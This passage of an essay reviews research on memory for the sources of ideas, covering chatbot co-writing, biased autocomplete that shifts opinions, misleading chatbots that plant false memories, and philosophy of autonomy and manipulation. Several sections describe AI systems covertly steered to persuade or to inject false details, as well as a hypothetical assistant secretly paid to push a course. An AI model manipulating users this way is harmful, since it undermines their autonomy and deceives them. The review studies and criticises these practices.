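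*Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016), which Jarrett describes in *You're more likely to be (unintentionally) plagiarised* (2016), reports similar experiments in which people also gave away their own ideas more often than they claimed someone else's. The researchers advise anyone reconstructing a conversation to recall both people's contributions at the same time, because errors that depended on who the partner was disappeared when participants did this. Jarrett also quotes them conceding that participants may not have cared who first named an item of clothing in the way that people care who had a scientific or business idea. Experiments like these can show that people make source errors without wanting credit, but they provide little evidence about whether wanting credit adds further errors when the idea is valuable.

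### What comes to mind and how people check it

Recall involves both retrieving an answer and judging its source. Experiment 3 separated these steps by having 81 people write down everything they thought of, including answers they knew were new or came from the wrong source.

People thought of their own answers more easily, even when they were trying to recall their partner's. Each person had originally given 64 answers. Those trying to recall their own wrote down an average of 49 of them somewhere on the sheet, along with 32 of their partner's. Those trying to recall their partner's wrote down 35 of those and 41 of their own.

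When the wrong person's answers came to mind, people rejected most of them. Based on group averages, after a day, people recalling their own answers accepted about 8 percent of the partner's answers that came to mind, and people recalling the partner's answers accepted about 13 percent of their own. After a week, the figures were 29 and 31 percent. People credited their own answers to the partner more often than the reverse, which Hollins and colleagues attribute both to what came to mind and to less strict checking. The evidence for the first cause is stronger. For answers from the original session, the difference in checking fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066).

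Delay had a different effect. After a week, people thought of slightly fewer wrong-source answers than after a day, but accepted far more of them. They may have forgotten the details that would have identified the source, or lowered their standard for what to include. Either change would affect both how often people claimed ideas that weren't theirs and how often they gave away their own, and both errors did rise.

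Hollins and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out that the instruction to write everything down changed how people searched their memories. However, the answers people accepted followed much the same pattern as in Experiment 2a, where people were not given that instruction.

### The "it had to be you" effect

People also wrote down answers that neither partner had given. These came to mind about equally often when people were recalling their own answers and when they were recalling their partner's. But after a day, people accepted about 17 percent of the new answers in the first task as their own, and 48 percent of those in the second as their partner's. After a week, the figures were 27 and 52 percent.

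The usual explanation for the "it had to be you" effect is that people expect to remember thinking of their own ideas, so when they don't, they conclude that the idea came from outside. Suppose a café owner wrongly remembers discussing a loyalty card with the chatbot. The owner can't remember coming up with the idea, since nobody did, and so decides that the chatbot suggested it. The same reasoning would lead the owner to credit the chatbot with one of their own ideas once they had forgotten thinking of it.

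Research on telling imagined events from real ones gives mixed support. *Monitoring what is real* reports an experiment in which people more often misattributed memories to an outside source than to themselves, and offers poor memory of their own mental work as one possible explanation. But *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, a multi-site study with 1,375 people in its memory task, found the reverse. Participants mistook an average of 6.26 heard items for imagined ones, and only 4.04 imagined items for heard ones. The tendency to credit an outside source is therefore not a fixed property of memory, so researchers would need to test whether it occurs with chatbots.

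### Why people still claim too much of joint work

There is good evidence that people overrate their own part in shared work. Hollins and colleagues describe 1979 studies by Ross and Sicoly in which spouses judged how much of the housework each did, and supervisors and students judged how much each had contributed to a thesis. People credited themselves with most of the joint work, and the two partners' shares often added up to more than the whole. Such findings can make mistakenly claiming someone else's idea seem self-serving. Hollins and colleagues trace the word "kleptomnesia", which implies a kind of theft, to Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini's 1999 paper, *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*. But the three experiments in that paper varied how similar the sources were, whether people were distracted and the setting in which they recalled the ideas, all of which affect how well people can judge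 a source, whatever their motives.

People can overrate their share of the work without any bias in how they label individual ideas. In the two-column experiment, a week after the session, people wrote an average of 24.2 answers, right or wrong, under their own name and 19.2 under their partner's. Judging by these columns, a person would have claimed 56 percent of the work, and two such partners would together have claimed 111 percent. But people put 3.6 of their own answers in their partner's column and only 3.2 of their partner's in their own, so the inflated share came from recalling more of what they had done themselves.

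Research on larger teams points to a similar cause. In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley argue that people over-claim partly because they focus more on their own contributions than on everyone else's. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40* reports that in some of their teams of eight or more, the claims added up to over 140 percent. In a team of eight, a total of 140 percent means an average claim of 17.5 percent, when the true average is 12.5. People over-claimed less when they first estimated how much the others had done, which is easier to explain if they had overlooked the others' work than if they were determined to take credit for it.

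Group size affects judgments about individual ideas in the opposite way. Suppose four people produce 100 ideas, 25 of them Maya's. Maya later remembers the source of 40 percent of the ideas and guesses the rest. She guesses "someone else" three quarters of the time because the others produced three quarters of the ideas.

Own ideas given away = 0.6 × 0.75 = 45 percent

Others' ideas claimed = 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 percent

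Maya has made equally many errors of each kind, since 45 percent of 25 ideas and 15 percent of 75 ideas are both 11.25. Her rate of giving credit away is three times her rate of taking it only because there were three times as many ideas from other people as from her.

In every recognition experiment by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, participants worked in groups and gave their own ideas away more often than they claimed other people's. Results from pairs complicate this finding. When Hollins and colleagues used pairs instead of groups, the counts based on original source no longer showed a clear lean towards giving ideas away.

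### The direction of errors with an AI

Zindulka and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal contributions by having the person and the chatbot each supply half of the material. In the table below, the rows for single workflows are 100 minus their accuracy figures. Their paper does not report the averages, which weight the two workflows equally.

| Judgment | Workflow | AI's contribution claimed | Own contribution given away |
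|---|---|---|---|
| Source of idea | Same source for idea and sentence | 20.7% | 7.6% |
| Source of idea | Mixed | 62.3% | 36.0% |
| Source of idea | Average | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Source of sentence | Same source for idea and sentence | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Source of sentence | Mixed | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Source of sentence | Average | 15.4% | 14.8% |

People claimed the chatbot's sentences as their own and credited it with theirs at almost the same rate, as Hollins and colleagues would expect. With ideas, however, they claimed the chatbot's nearly twice as often as they credited it with their own.

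Who wrote the accompanying sentence cannot explain all of this lean. If people had assumed equally strongly in both mixed workflows that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea, the two errors would have been equally common there. Instead, their rates differed by 26 points, and by 13 points in the same direction when the idea and the sentence had the same source.

Some of the lean toward claiming the AI's ideas may come from the scoring, which treated an idea copied from the chatbot as the AI's even if the participant had put it into the prompt. Nothing in the design would inflate the number of ideas given away to the same extent. The participants had also done some writing on half of the chatbot's ideas, whereas participants in the four experiments by Hollins and colleagues did no further work on their partner's answers. An earlier study by Perfect, Field and Jones found that people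 gave away more ideas than they claimed when they had left the ideas alone, but claimed more than they gave away when they had tried to improve them.

When participants in Zindulka and colleagues' study could not remember a source, they guessed "AI" 43 percent of the time for ideas and 60 percent for sentences. The researchers suggest that an abstract idea feels like one's own thought, particularly after one has developed it, while a fluent, complete sentence resembles what a chatbot writes.

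The 60 percent figure is less certain than it looks. If the guessing rate is the number of giving-away errors divided by all errors, as in the simple model of remembering and guessing, the averages in the table give 34 percent for ideas and 49 percent for sentences. Both are about ten points lower than the published estimates, possibly because those come from a different statistical model. But the published estimates also use a single guessing rate both for sentences from the first session whose source people forgot and for new sentences they wrongly recognised.

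The "it had to be you" effect predicts that people usually credit falsely recognised sentences to the chatbot. If they did so here, that would raise the estimates for both ideas and sentences. Some participants had another reason to do this, because they took brand names as a sign of AI writing and some of the new sentences contained invented names. The data are public, so others could calculate the guessing rate separately for old and new sentences. Until someone does, it is uncertain whether people tend to credit the AI when they forget who wrote a sentence they actually worked on.

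This test partly supports Hollins and colleagues' view. Participants often made both errors. Their errors about sentences split evenly between the two, which is hard to reconcile with a general wish to take credit from the AI, although people may care less about owning a sentence than an idea. Researchers who asked users only which AI ideas they had mistakenly claimed would miss more than a third of the errors about ideas.

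Those who think people mainly claim the AI's ideas can reply that people in this experiment claimed more of the chatbot's ideas than they gave away of their own. Suppose a person and a chatbot each contribute 100 ideas, and each writes up half of their own and half of the other's. At the experiment's average rates, the person would take credit for 78.2 of their own ideas and 41.5 of the chatbot's, or about 60 percent of the total. For sentences, the same calculation gives just over 50 percent. The person could correctly report that the chatbot wrote half of the text, yet be wrong about who wrote roughly 15 percent of the sentences.

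## The case that much of the AI's influence is never noticed

People can say whose idea something was only if they have a particular idea in mind. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* did, because the test showed them a sentence about each idea. But an AI may also influence people through suggestions they have completely forgotten, or through text they never regarded as a suggestion.

The café owner could lose track of the chatbot's influence in three ways. The owner might notice the suggestion to rent the back room to language teachers and later forget who made it. The owner might forget the suggestion itself and later think of it as if it were new, which is the error that the generate-new task measures. Or the chatbot might change how the owner thinks without appearing to suggest anything. If every item on its list is a way to fill seats, the owner may start to judge quiet afternoons by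 the number of customers rather than by how much each one spends.

When the business partner asks whose idea the language teachers were, the owner may answer wrongly. But the partner is unlikely to even ask who decided that empty seats were the problem. To detect this kind of influence, researchers compare people who used an AI with people who did not, and ask the users whether they noticed any influence.

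Forgotten suggestions are the least studied of these influences. No one appears to have published a generate-new test with a chatbot. Zindulka and colleagues' participants failed to recognise some of the chatbot's ideas and could later have offered some of those as new, but the experiment did not test this. There is much more evidence on opinions.

### Opinions that shift while people write

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. Everyone else had a writing assistant, built on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good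 for society when assisting one group and bad when assisting another.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without its help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from it, so they did not simply accept whatever it offered. In a survey after the writing task, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group. The effects were small, with an effect size d (the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers) of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

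Few people noticed that the assistant was one-sided. Raters judged a sample of its complete sentences and found that 86 percent supported the intended view. But only 10 percent of the participants who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those who disagreed. About 20 percent of those who disagreed said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34 percent of those who agreed.

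The evidence that people missed the slant is stronger than the evidence that they missed its effect on them. Everyone with an assistant received slanted suggestions, so anyone who called them balanced was probably mistaken. But the assistant did not necessarily change everyone's opinion, and some of those who denied any influence may have been right. If answers to the survey question are scored −1, 0 or 1, an effect of 0.22 is an average shift of about 0.18 points, which could happen if 18 percent of people moved one step and nobody else moved. Between 20 and 34 percent of people reported some influence, so everyone whose opinion changed could have noticed. To find out, researchers would need to compare each person's change of opinion with that person's account of it.

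People's memory of their earlier opinions may also be unreliable. At the end of the study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought of social media before taking part. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar, but the assistant shifted these recollections too, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. If the recollections shifted in the same direction as current opinions, as seems likely, people who compare their current opinions with the ones they remember will underestimate how much they have changed.

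*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) later examined what happens during the writing, using the same topic and much the same software. The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session, while replaying the session to them, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then developed whatever topic a suggestion had raised. They felt in full control because in principle they could always edit the text.

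In the logs, topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. A writer could therefore take a topic from the assistant and write every word about it themselves. But the assistant also continued what the writer had already typed, so some of the link may come from writers influencing the suggestions. Someone whose essay was already heading towards mental health, for example, would probably have received suggestions about it.

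People can often report using an AI's suggestion when asked about it straight away. In a small study, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), participants were questioned immediately after each task and reported using the suggestion in 37 of 47 responses. Many expected that they would have written something different without it. It is harder for people to judge whether a series of suggestions has changed their opinion. Mor Naaman, a co-author of the social media experiment, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

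### Whether good arguments explain the shift

People may change their minds because an assistant gives them a good argument they hadn't considered. They might reasonably say that the assistant was balanced and that their new opinion was their own. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because participants' writing favoured the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas convincing arguments should have changed the writing gradually. This argument is not very persuasive, because the first sentence could contain the assistant's words and so does not show when the writer's opinion changed.

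The more informative result is that the two versions of the assistant moved people in opposite directions, so the shift cannot simply be people discovering which side has the better case. But both sides have reasonable arguments, and people who see only one side's arguments may well move towards that side.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues that tested this explanation more directly. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

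On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone can explain at most part of the shift. People might have skimmed the list, which they read only once, whereas the suggestions appeared just as they were wondering what to write next.

About 30 percent of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among these people. Williams-Ceci is more cautious, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which could just mean that the average still moved when the researchers counted them. If people who rejected every suggestion did shift, reading a suggestion must be enough to influence someone, and a log of accepted text would not record that influence.

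The second experiment had 1,097 participants, and the researchers measured their opinions weeks before the writing task so that they didn't have to rely on people's memories of what they used to think. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Those participants' opinions moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not move, so writing an essay on the topic does not explain the change.

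According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the participants who used the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the second experiment, the researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift.

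The participants who were warned did not measurably discount the suggestions. This is striking because it matters whether a source is balanced, even if all its arguments are good. Suppose the café owner reads eight arguments for a loyalty card and one against. If the chatbot listed every serious argument it could find, the eight-to-one split is some reason to think a card would work. If it was instructed to promote loyalty cards, the split is almost no evidence. Someone who learns about the instructions should become less confident, but not necessarily return to their original view, because a one-sided source can still make a valid point.

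Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological cause. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or inferred their opinions from it. The AI's arguments may also have come to mind more easily when they answered the survey.

These experiments used a deliberately biased assistant. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias, so an ordinary assistant could have a much smaller effect. The researchers also surveyed people soon after the writing task, so it is unclear whether the new opinions lasted.

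### Working alone after using an AI

Another way to look for unnoticed influence is to have people work with an AI and then take it away. They may keep producing its ideas or repeating its mistakes, even though a record of who wrote what in the later work would show no AI involvement.

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 460 people thought of creative uses for three everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe. For each object, one group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, another saw seven general strategies for thinking of ideas, and a control group had no help. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone worked on a new object without help.

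In this last round, people who had seen the AI's ideas were about as original as the control group and their ideas were about as varied, with no statistically significant differences. People who had seen the strategies produced less original ideas than the control group (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more alike (p = 0.017). Ideas also remained more similar across people in this group. Because the object was new, participants had little opportunity to repeat particular ideas, so the experiment is a better test of whether a way of thinking persists than of whether suggestions return as new ideas. It also doesn't show that the influence went unnoticed, since someone who has just read seven strategies may reuse them deliberately.

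*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students for longer. On days two to six of a week-long experiment, 31 of them used ChatGPT for creative tasks while the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days one, seven and 30. The researchers used a language model to score how similar in meaning each group's ideas were.

On the task of finding new uses for objects, the two groups scored almost the same on the first day. While the ChatGPT group had access to the tool, its ideas were 0.09 to 0.16 points more alike than the other group's. The gap fell to 0.03 on day seven but was 0.06 on day 30, when the scores were 0.39 and 0.33. Liu and colleagues conclude that this similarity persists after people stop using ChatGPT.

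The study needs a control group because people often think of the same uses for an object without any help. That group's similarity scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the day, so a score of 0.39 would mean little by itself. These scores show how much similarity to expect by coincidence, like Brown and Murphy's chance baseline. But they do not show that the extra similarity came from ChatGPT's ideas. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare the students' later ideas with what ChatGPT had told them.

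There are other reasons to treat the day-30 result with caution. The gap doubled over the month, but it should have shrunk if memories of ChatGPT's ideas were responsible. Each student's ideas appear in many comparisons, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is, and the paper does not report whether the researchers corrected for this. The paper is also inconsistent about novelty on day 30, reporting no difference between the two groups in the text but a significant one in a table.

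The evidence is clearer for mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified images in a simulated medical task, with or without recommendations from a biased AI. Those who had received recommendations made the same errors as the AI when they later worked without it. People may reach the same correct answer independently, but they are much less likely to make the same specific mistake by chance, so coincidence is a poor explanation. The group that received no recommendations shows how often people make that mistake on their own.

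*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a similar effect with a different control. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, first in 150 trials without the AI. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and working with the AI increased their own bias. The first 150 trials provided a baseline that separates this increase from any bias participants started with.

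In both cases, people may have known that they were learning from the AI but not that it was wrong. This could explain why warnings seem to work better here than they did for biased autocomplete. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a follow-up to Vicente and Matute's study, found that people picked up less of the AI's bias when they knew it could make mistakes. Someone classifying an image can check the AI's recommendation against the image, but someone writing an essay on the death penalty has no such simple check.

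### False memories from conversation

A chatbot can also change what people remember of something they read elsewhere. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read a news article on one of three subjects, such as elections in Thailand. After a short unrelated task, participants either did nothing more with the article, read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots were honest, while the rest mixed false details with accurate ones. Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the article. Five of the points were false.

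People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported more false memories than any other group and remembered the fewest true points. The honest chatbot did not have this effect, which shows that discussing an article does not cause it by itself. Other participants read misleading summaries, which gave them false information without a conversation. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that these summaries produced slightly more false memories than the honest conditions, but that the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract says only that misleading summaries increased false memories. In both accounts, the misleading chatbot had a larger effect than the misleading summaries.

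*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), an earlier study of witness interviews, suggests why conversation might be worse than reading. In one exchange, a chatbot introduced the detail that the robbers had arrived by car, when they had come on foot. After the witness accepted this, the chatbot confirmed the answer, repeated it and explained why it was important. By then the witness had heard the detail several times and had also stated it.

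A participant who wrongly says that a point was in the article has made a source error by confusing the chatbot with the article. But the test doesn't show how the error happened. The participant may have noticed the new detail during the conversation and later forgotten that it came from the chatbot, or may never have noticed that it was new, having assumed that the chatbot was describing what they had just read. Asking participants during the conversation whether each statement matched the article would help distinguish these explanations, but it would make them more alert to discrepancies. The study also tested memory within the same session, for articles that had no personal importance to the participants.

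### Mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own

People may also fail to notice how much they depend on a source, even one they consulted deliberately. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 participants. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) also describes these experiments. In the first, people answered ten general-knowledge questions with or without Google. Those who used Google got more answers right, but they also rated their own memory more highly. In later experiments, people who had used Google predicted that they would do better on a second test without it, but they did no better than anyone else.

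One explanation is that people felt good about getting the answers right. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025) mentions performance expectations and a tendency to credit success to one's own ability as possible causes of such effects. Ward's fourth experiment gives this explanation some support. People who worked without Google but believed a false report that they had scored eight out of ten were as confident in their memory as those who had used Google.

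Two other experiments suggest that success in finding answers doesn't fully explain people's confidence. People who had to write down an answer before searching were less confident than those who searched straight away. When Google took 25 seconds to show its results, its users were no more confident than people who had worked without it. In both experiments, people could still look up the right answers, so success alone should have raised their confidence. Ward's explanation is that a fast search gives people no time to discover that they don't know the answer. Naaman follows a similar principle when writing, and told Science News about putting down some thoughts before using AI, to be sure that the "seed" of the idea was Naaman's own.

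Only the eighth experiment tested source memory directly. People answered 50 questions from their own knowledge, with Google, or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They then saw these questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users were less accurate than Wikipedia users, and more often attributed answers they had found online to their own knowledge. The Wikipedia group is a useful control because its members also looked up their answers. Ward suggests that having to find the answer within a page reminded them that it came from elsewhere.

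Ward's results with Google do not clearly predict how people would treat a chatbot's answers. Like Google, a chatbot gives a quick, direct answer with little surrounding material. But its users also visibly exchange messages with it, which may remind them that the answer came from someone or something else. The closest test with generative AI, *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), found that seeing the AI's advice increased people's confidence both in the AI and in their own performance on the task. The researchers conclude that participants "did not fully misattribute learnt knowledge to themselves". For other kinds of task, participants seemed to rely on their existing beliefs about their abilities, which suggests that the boost was narrower than the one Ward found. But the study measured confidence, and a person can trust an AI more while still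 forgetting which answers it supplied. Repeating Ward's eighth experiment with a chatbot in place of Google would test this directly.

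## The case that origin does not matter once a person endorses an idea, and what consent requires

People may often forget which ideas came from an AI without it mattering much. Suppose the café owner has worked out what the back room would earn, spoken to two language teachers and decided that the plan suits the café. The owner can explain why the plan is good and will take the blame if it fails. On the fourth view, the plan is therefore the owner's, whoever thought of it first.

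Memory experiments measure whether people remember who first thought of an idea, and endorsing the idea doesn't change who that was. When the business partner asks whose idea the plan was, the partner may mean who first thought of it. In that case, an owner who says "mine" is wrong if the chatbot suggested it. But the partner may instead want to know whose judgment the plan reflects and who will answer for it. The fourth view is about this second question, not about credit.

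### Making a desire one's own by endorsing it

Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in terms of desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. Course notes from Pomona College quote his example of an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The addict can meaningfully say that the force moving them to take the drug is not their own. For Frankfurt, people exercise free will when they make the desires they act on match the desires they want to act on.

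This test concerns how a person's desires fit together now, so it seems to leave no role for where they came from. In Gerald Dworkin's related account, an autonomous person can want anything, and can even choose a life of obeying others. But Dworkin also required "procedural independence", meaning that deception or manipulation must not have produced the endorsement, so he did not go as far as claiming that origin never matters.

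The best argument for that claim is that people pick up ambitions from parents, teachers, books and chance remarks, so if an outside origin disqualified a desire, almost nobody would have any of their own. The claim is also attractive in practice because people remember sources badly. The café owner may not be able to work out who suggested the language teachers, but can still check whether they would pay enough rent.

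Critics ask why a second-order desire should represent the person, when it is just another desire. We could ask whether the person endorses that desire too, and so on without end. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters quotes Gary Watson's 1975 complaint that it is arbitrary to end the series by saying the person has made a "decisive commitment". Frankfurt later conceded that this notion was "terribly obscure".

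Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, adds that higher-order desires may themselves result from indoctrination or manipulation. This objection applies to long conversations with an assistant, because the assistant can supply both a plan and the standard for judging it. If the chatbot led the café owner to think of quiet afternoons as a problem of empty seats, the owner may endorse the language teachers because they fill seats. The owner has genuinely reflected on the plan, but using a standard they never examined.

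### Assistants as part of the thinker

Another argument is that the assistant is not really an outside source. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can include the tools they think with. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook for facts that other people would remember. *Enacting Media* lists reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility among the conditions for an external device to count as part of someone's mind. If an assistant met these conditions, asking whether an idea came from the user or the assistant would be rather like asking whether it came from the user or the user's memory.

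Clark has since applied this thinking to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is human nature to build thinking systems that include non-biological parts. In an interview quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes, Clark expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, provided that the stored information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. A chatbot that someone uses twice a month would probably not meet that condition.

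Not everyone accepts that tools can become part of a mind. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* contrasts the extended-mind view with "embedded" cognition, on which tools and surroundings support a person's thinking but remain outside it. Even those who accept the example of Otto can resist extending it to chatbots, because Otto's notebook contains facts he chose to write down, whereas a chatbot offers ideas the user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers considered whether a person must have consciously endorsed information in the past for it to count as part of their mind, but left the question open. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for drawing and writing with generative AI, and discusses risks to authenticity and the possibility that people's creative abilities will atrophy.

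The condition of trust also creates a problem. Otto's notebook is a candidate for being part of his mind partly because he relies on it without checking every entry. But a company runs the assistant, can change it overnight and may have interests that conflict with the user's. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds with online services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable. Users would notice an outage, but might not notice if the assistant started to favour an advertiser. If assistants are part of people's minds, it matters more who controls them.

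### Why a desire's history might matter

Other philosophers hold that a desire can fail to be a person's own because of how it arose. Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* supports this by comparing people with the same psychology but different pasts. Suppose one woman developed her devotion to work over many years, while brainwashers secretly gave another woman the same devotion overnight. Both now endorse it equally. If only the first woman's devotion is her own, then endorsing a desire now is not enough to make it one's own.

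In 1991, John Christman turned this idea into a test, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, regards this attention to history as a crucial advance in an approach that began with Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts. Christman left open whether the test also applies to beliefs, so it applies more clearly to a career ambition than to an estimate of what a back room would earn.

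A person can pass the test without remembering anything, because it depends on what they would have done had they paid attention. But applying it requires finding out how the desire developed. The person's answer may also be unreliable if the influence has changed the standards they now use to judge it. Christman told Mele that the rationality requirement should cover the person's present state as well as the past. That would exclude some unreliable answers, but a perfectly rational person can still reason from a goal that someone else planted.

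*Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* takes a position between the two. It holds that how a desire began does not matter, but it does matter whether the person has since engaged with it in the right way. The two women in Mele's comparison would then differ because one has spent years testing her devotion to work against experience, while the other has had it for a day.

### A career plan that began with an assistant

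In a hypothetical case, a hospital nurse named Leila asks an assistant what other work might suit her. It suggests retraining as a health data analyst, and they discuss the idea for an hour. Eight months later, Leila has forgotten that the assistant suggested the idea. She likes statistics, wants regular hours and is about to enrol on a course.

Suppose first that the assistant only aimed to help. On the endorsement view, the plan is Leila's because she has thought about it and wants it. Christman's test probably gives the same result, because if Leila read the old conversation, she would see that she had asked for suggestions and received them, and would have little reason to object. She would be wrong to tell a colleague that she thought of the plan unaided, but it is still her own choice even if she has forgotten where it came from.

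Suppose a training company was paying the assistant's provider for each enrolment, and the assistant had hidden instructions to recommend the company's course. Leila's reasons for wanting to be an analyst are the same. If only present endorsement counts, the plan is still hers. Under Christman's test, whether it is hers depends on whether she would have resisted had she known about the payments and instructions, and many people would.

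That result seems too harsh if the course suits her well. Leila could resent the steering and still be glad to have found the career. The intermediate position handles this better because it appears to let her make the plan her own by reconsidering it after she learns about the payment. A suspicious history would then be a reason to re-examine a desire, but not necessarily to give it up.

A defender of endorsement can reach much the same conclusion. Good reflection depends on having the relevant facts, and the payment is one of them. It may explain why the assistant never mentioned a cheaper course or a specialist nursing post, though it has no bearing on whether Leila likes statistics. She can check the fees and salaries herself, but it is much harder for her to notice options that nobody mentioned. So even if an idea's origin does not matter in itself, it matters as evidence about what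 a person may have missed.

The two sides disagree about whether the plan was Leila's before she learned of the payment. But under both views, she has good reason to want to know about the payment, and she doesn't need to remember which ideas came from an assistant with no hidden aim. Endorsement is also weaker evidence than it seems if people's preferences can change after false feedback about what they chose. A person who wrongly believes a plan was their own idea may like it partly for that reason.

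### Manipulation as hidden influence

The undisclosed payment suggests that the assistant manipulated Leila, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it in *Online Manipulation* (2019) as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's reasons, and coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but in both cases the person understands what is happening. Manipulation interferes with how people decide without their awareness, which deprives them of some of the authorship of their actions.

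Susser and colleagues illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of this person are not manipulating them. Other friends, who know that the person worries about gaining weight, covertly share articles about the calories in alcohol. These friends are manipulating the person, even though the articles may be accurate and the person is better off not drinking. The influence is manipulative because it is hidden, whether or not it leads to a bad decision.

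To count as manipulation, the hiding must also be intentional. An assistant that openly proposes a plan has not manipulated Leila just because she later forgets where it came from. If the assistant hid a commercial aim, it may have manipulated her even though she knew at the time that it was making a suggestion.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is unclear what has to be revealed for an influence not to count as hidden. A government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, for example, does not explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that people can generally rely on reasonable assumptions about why the warnings are there, but would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce them so that smokers would drink instead. Leila similarly assumes that a career suggestion reflects what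 she has told the assistant about herself. She needs to know if that assumption is false, but not how a language model works.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be open. In one of Klenk's examples, an online marketer named Zaire sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She understands exactly why she is seeing them, yet begins to doubt her decision not to have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) likewise points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation, although these are hard to miss. It also describes a variant in which only the influencer's intention has to be hidden, which fits Leila's case well.

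Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target discovers it. Whether someone is a manipulator would then depend partly on how alert the victim was, and governments might conclude that they should educate the public instead of regulating companies. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by separating successful manipulation from manipulative practices, which are strategies a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company could therefore be at fault even if a particular user saw through its methods.

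In experiments with AI autocomplete by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions. This raises a further difficulty for the claim by Susser and colleagues that once people become aware of an outside influence, they can take it into account like any other consideration. Zaire's situation may therefore be common. People are entitled to know about the influence, but disclosure may not enable them to control it.

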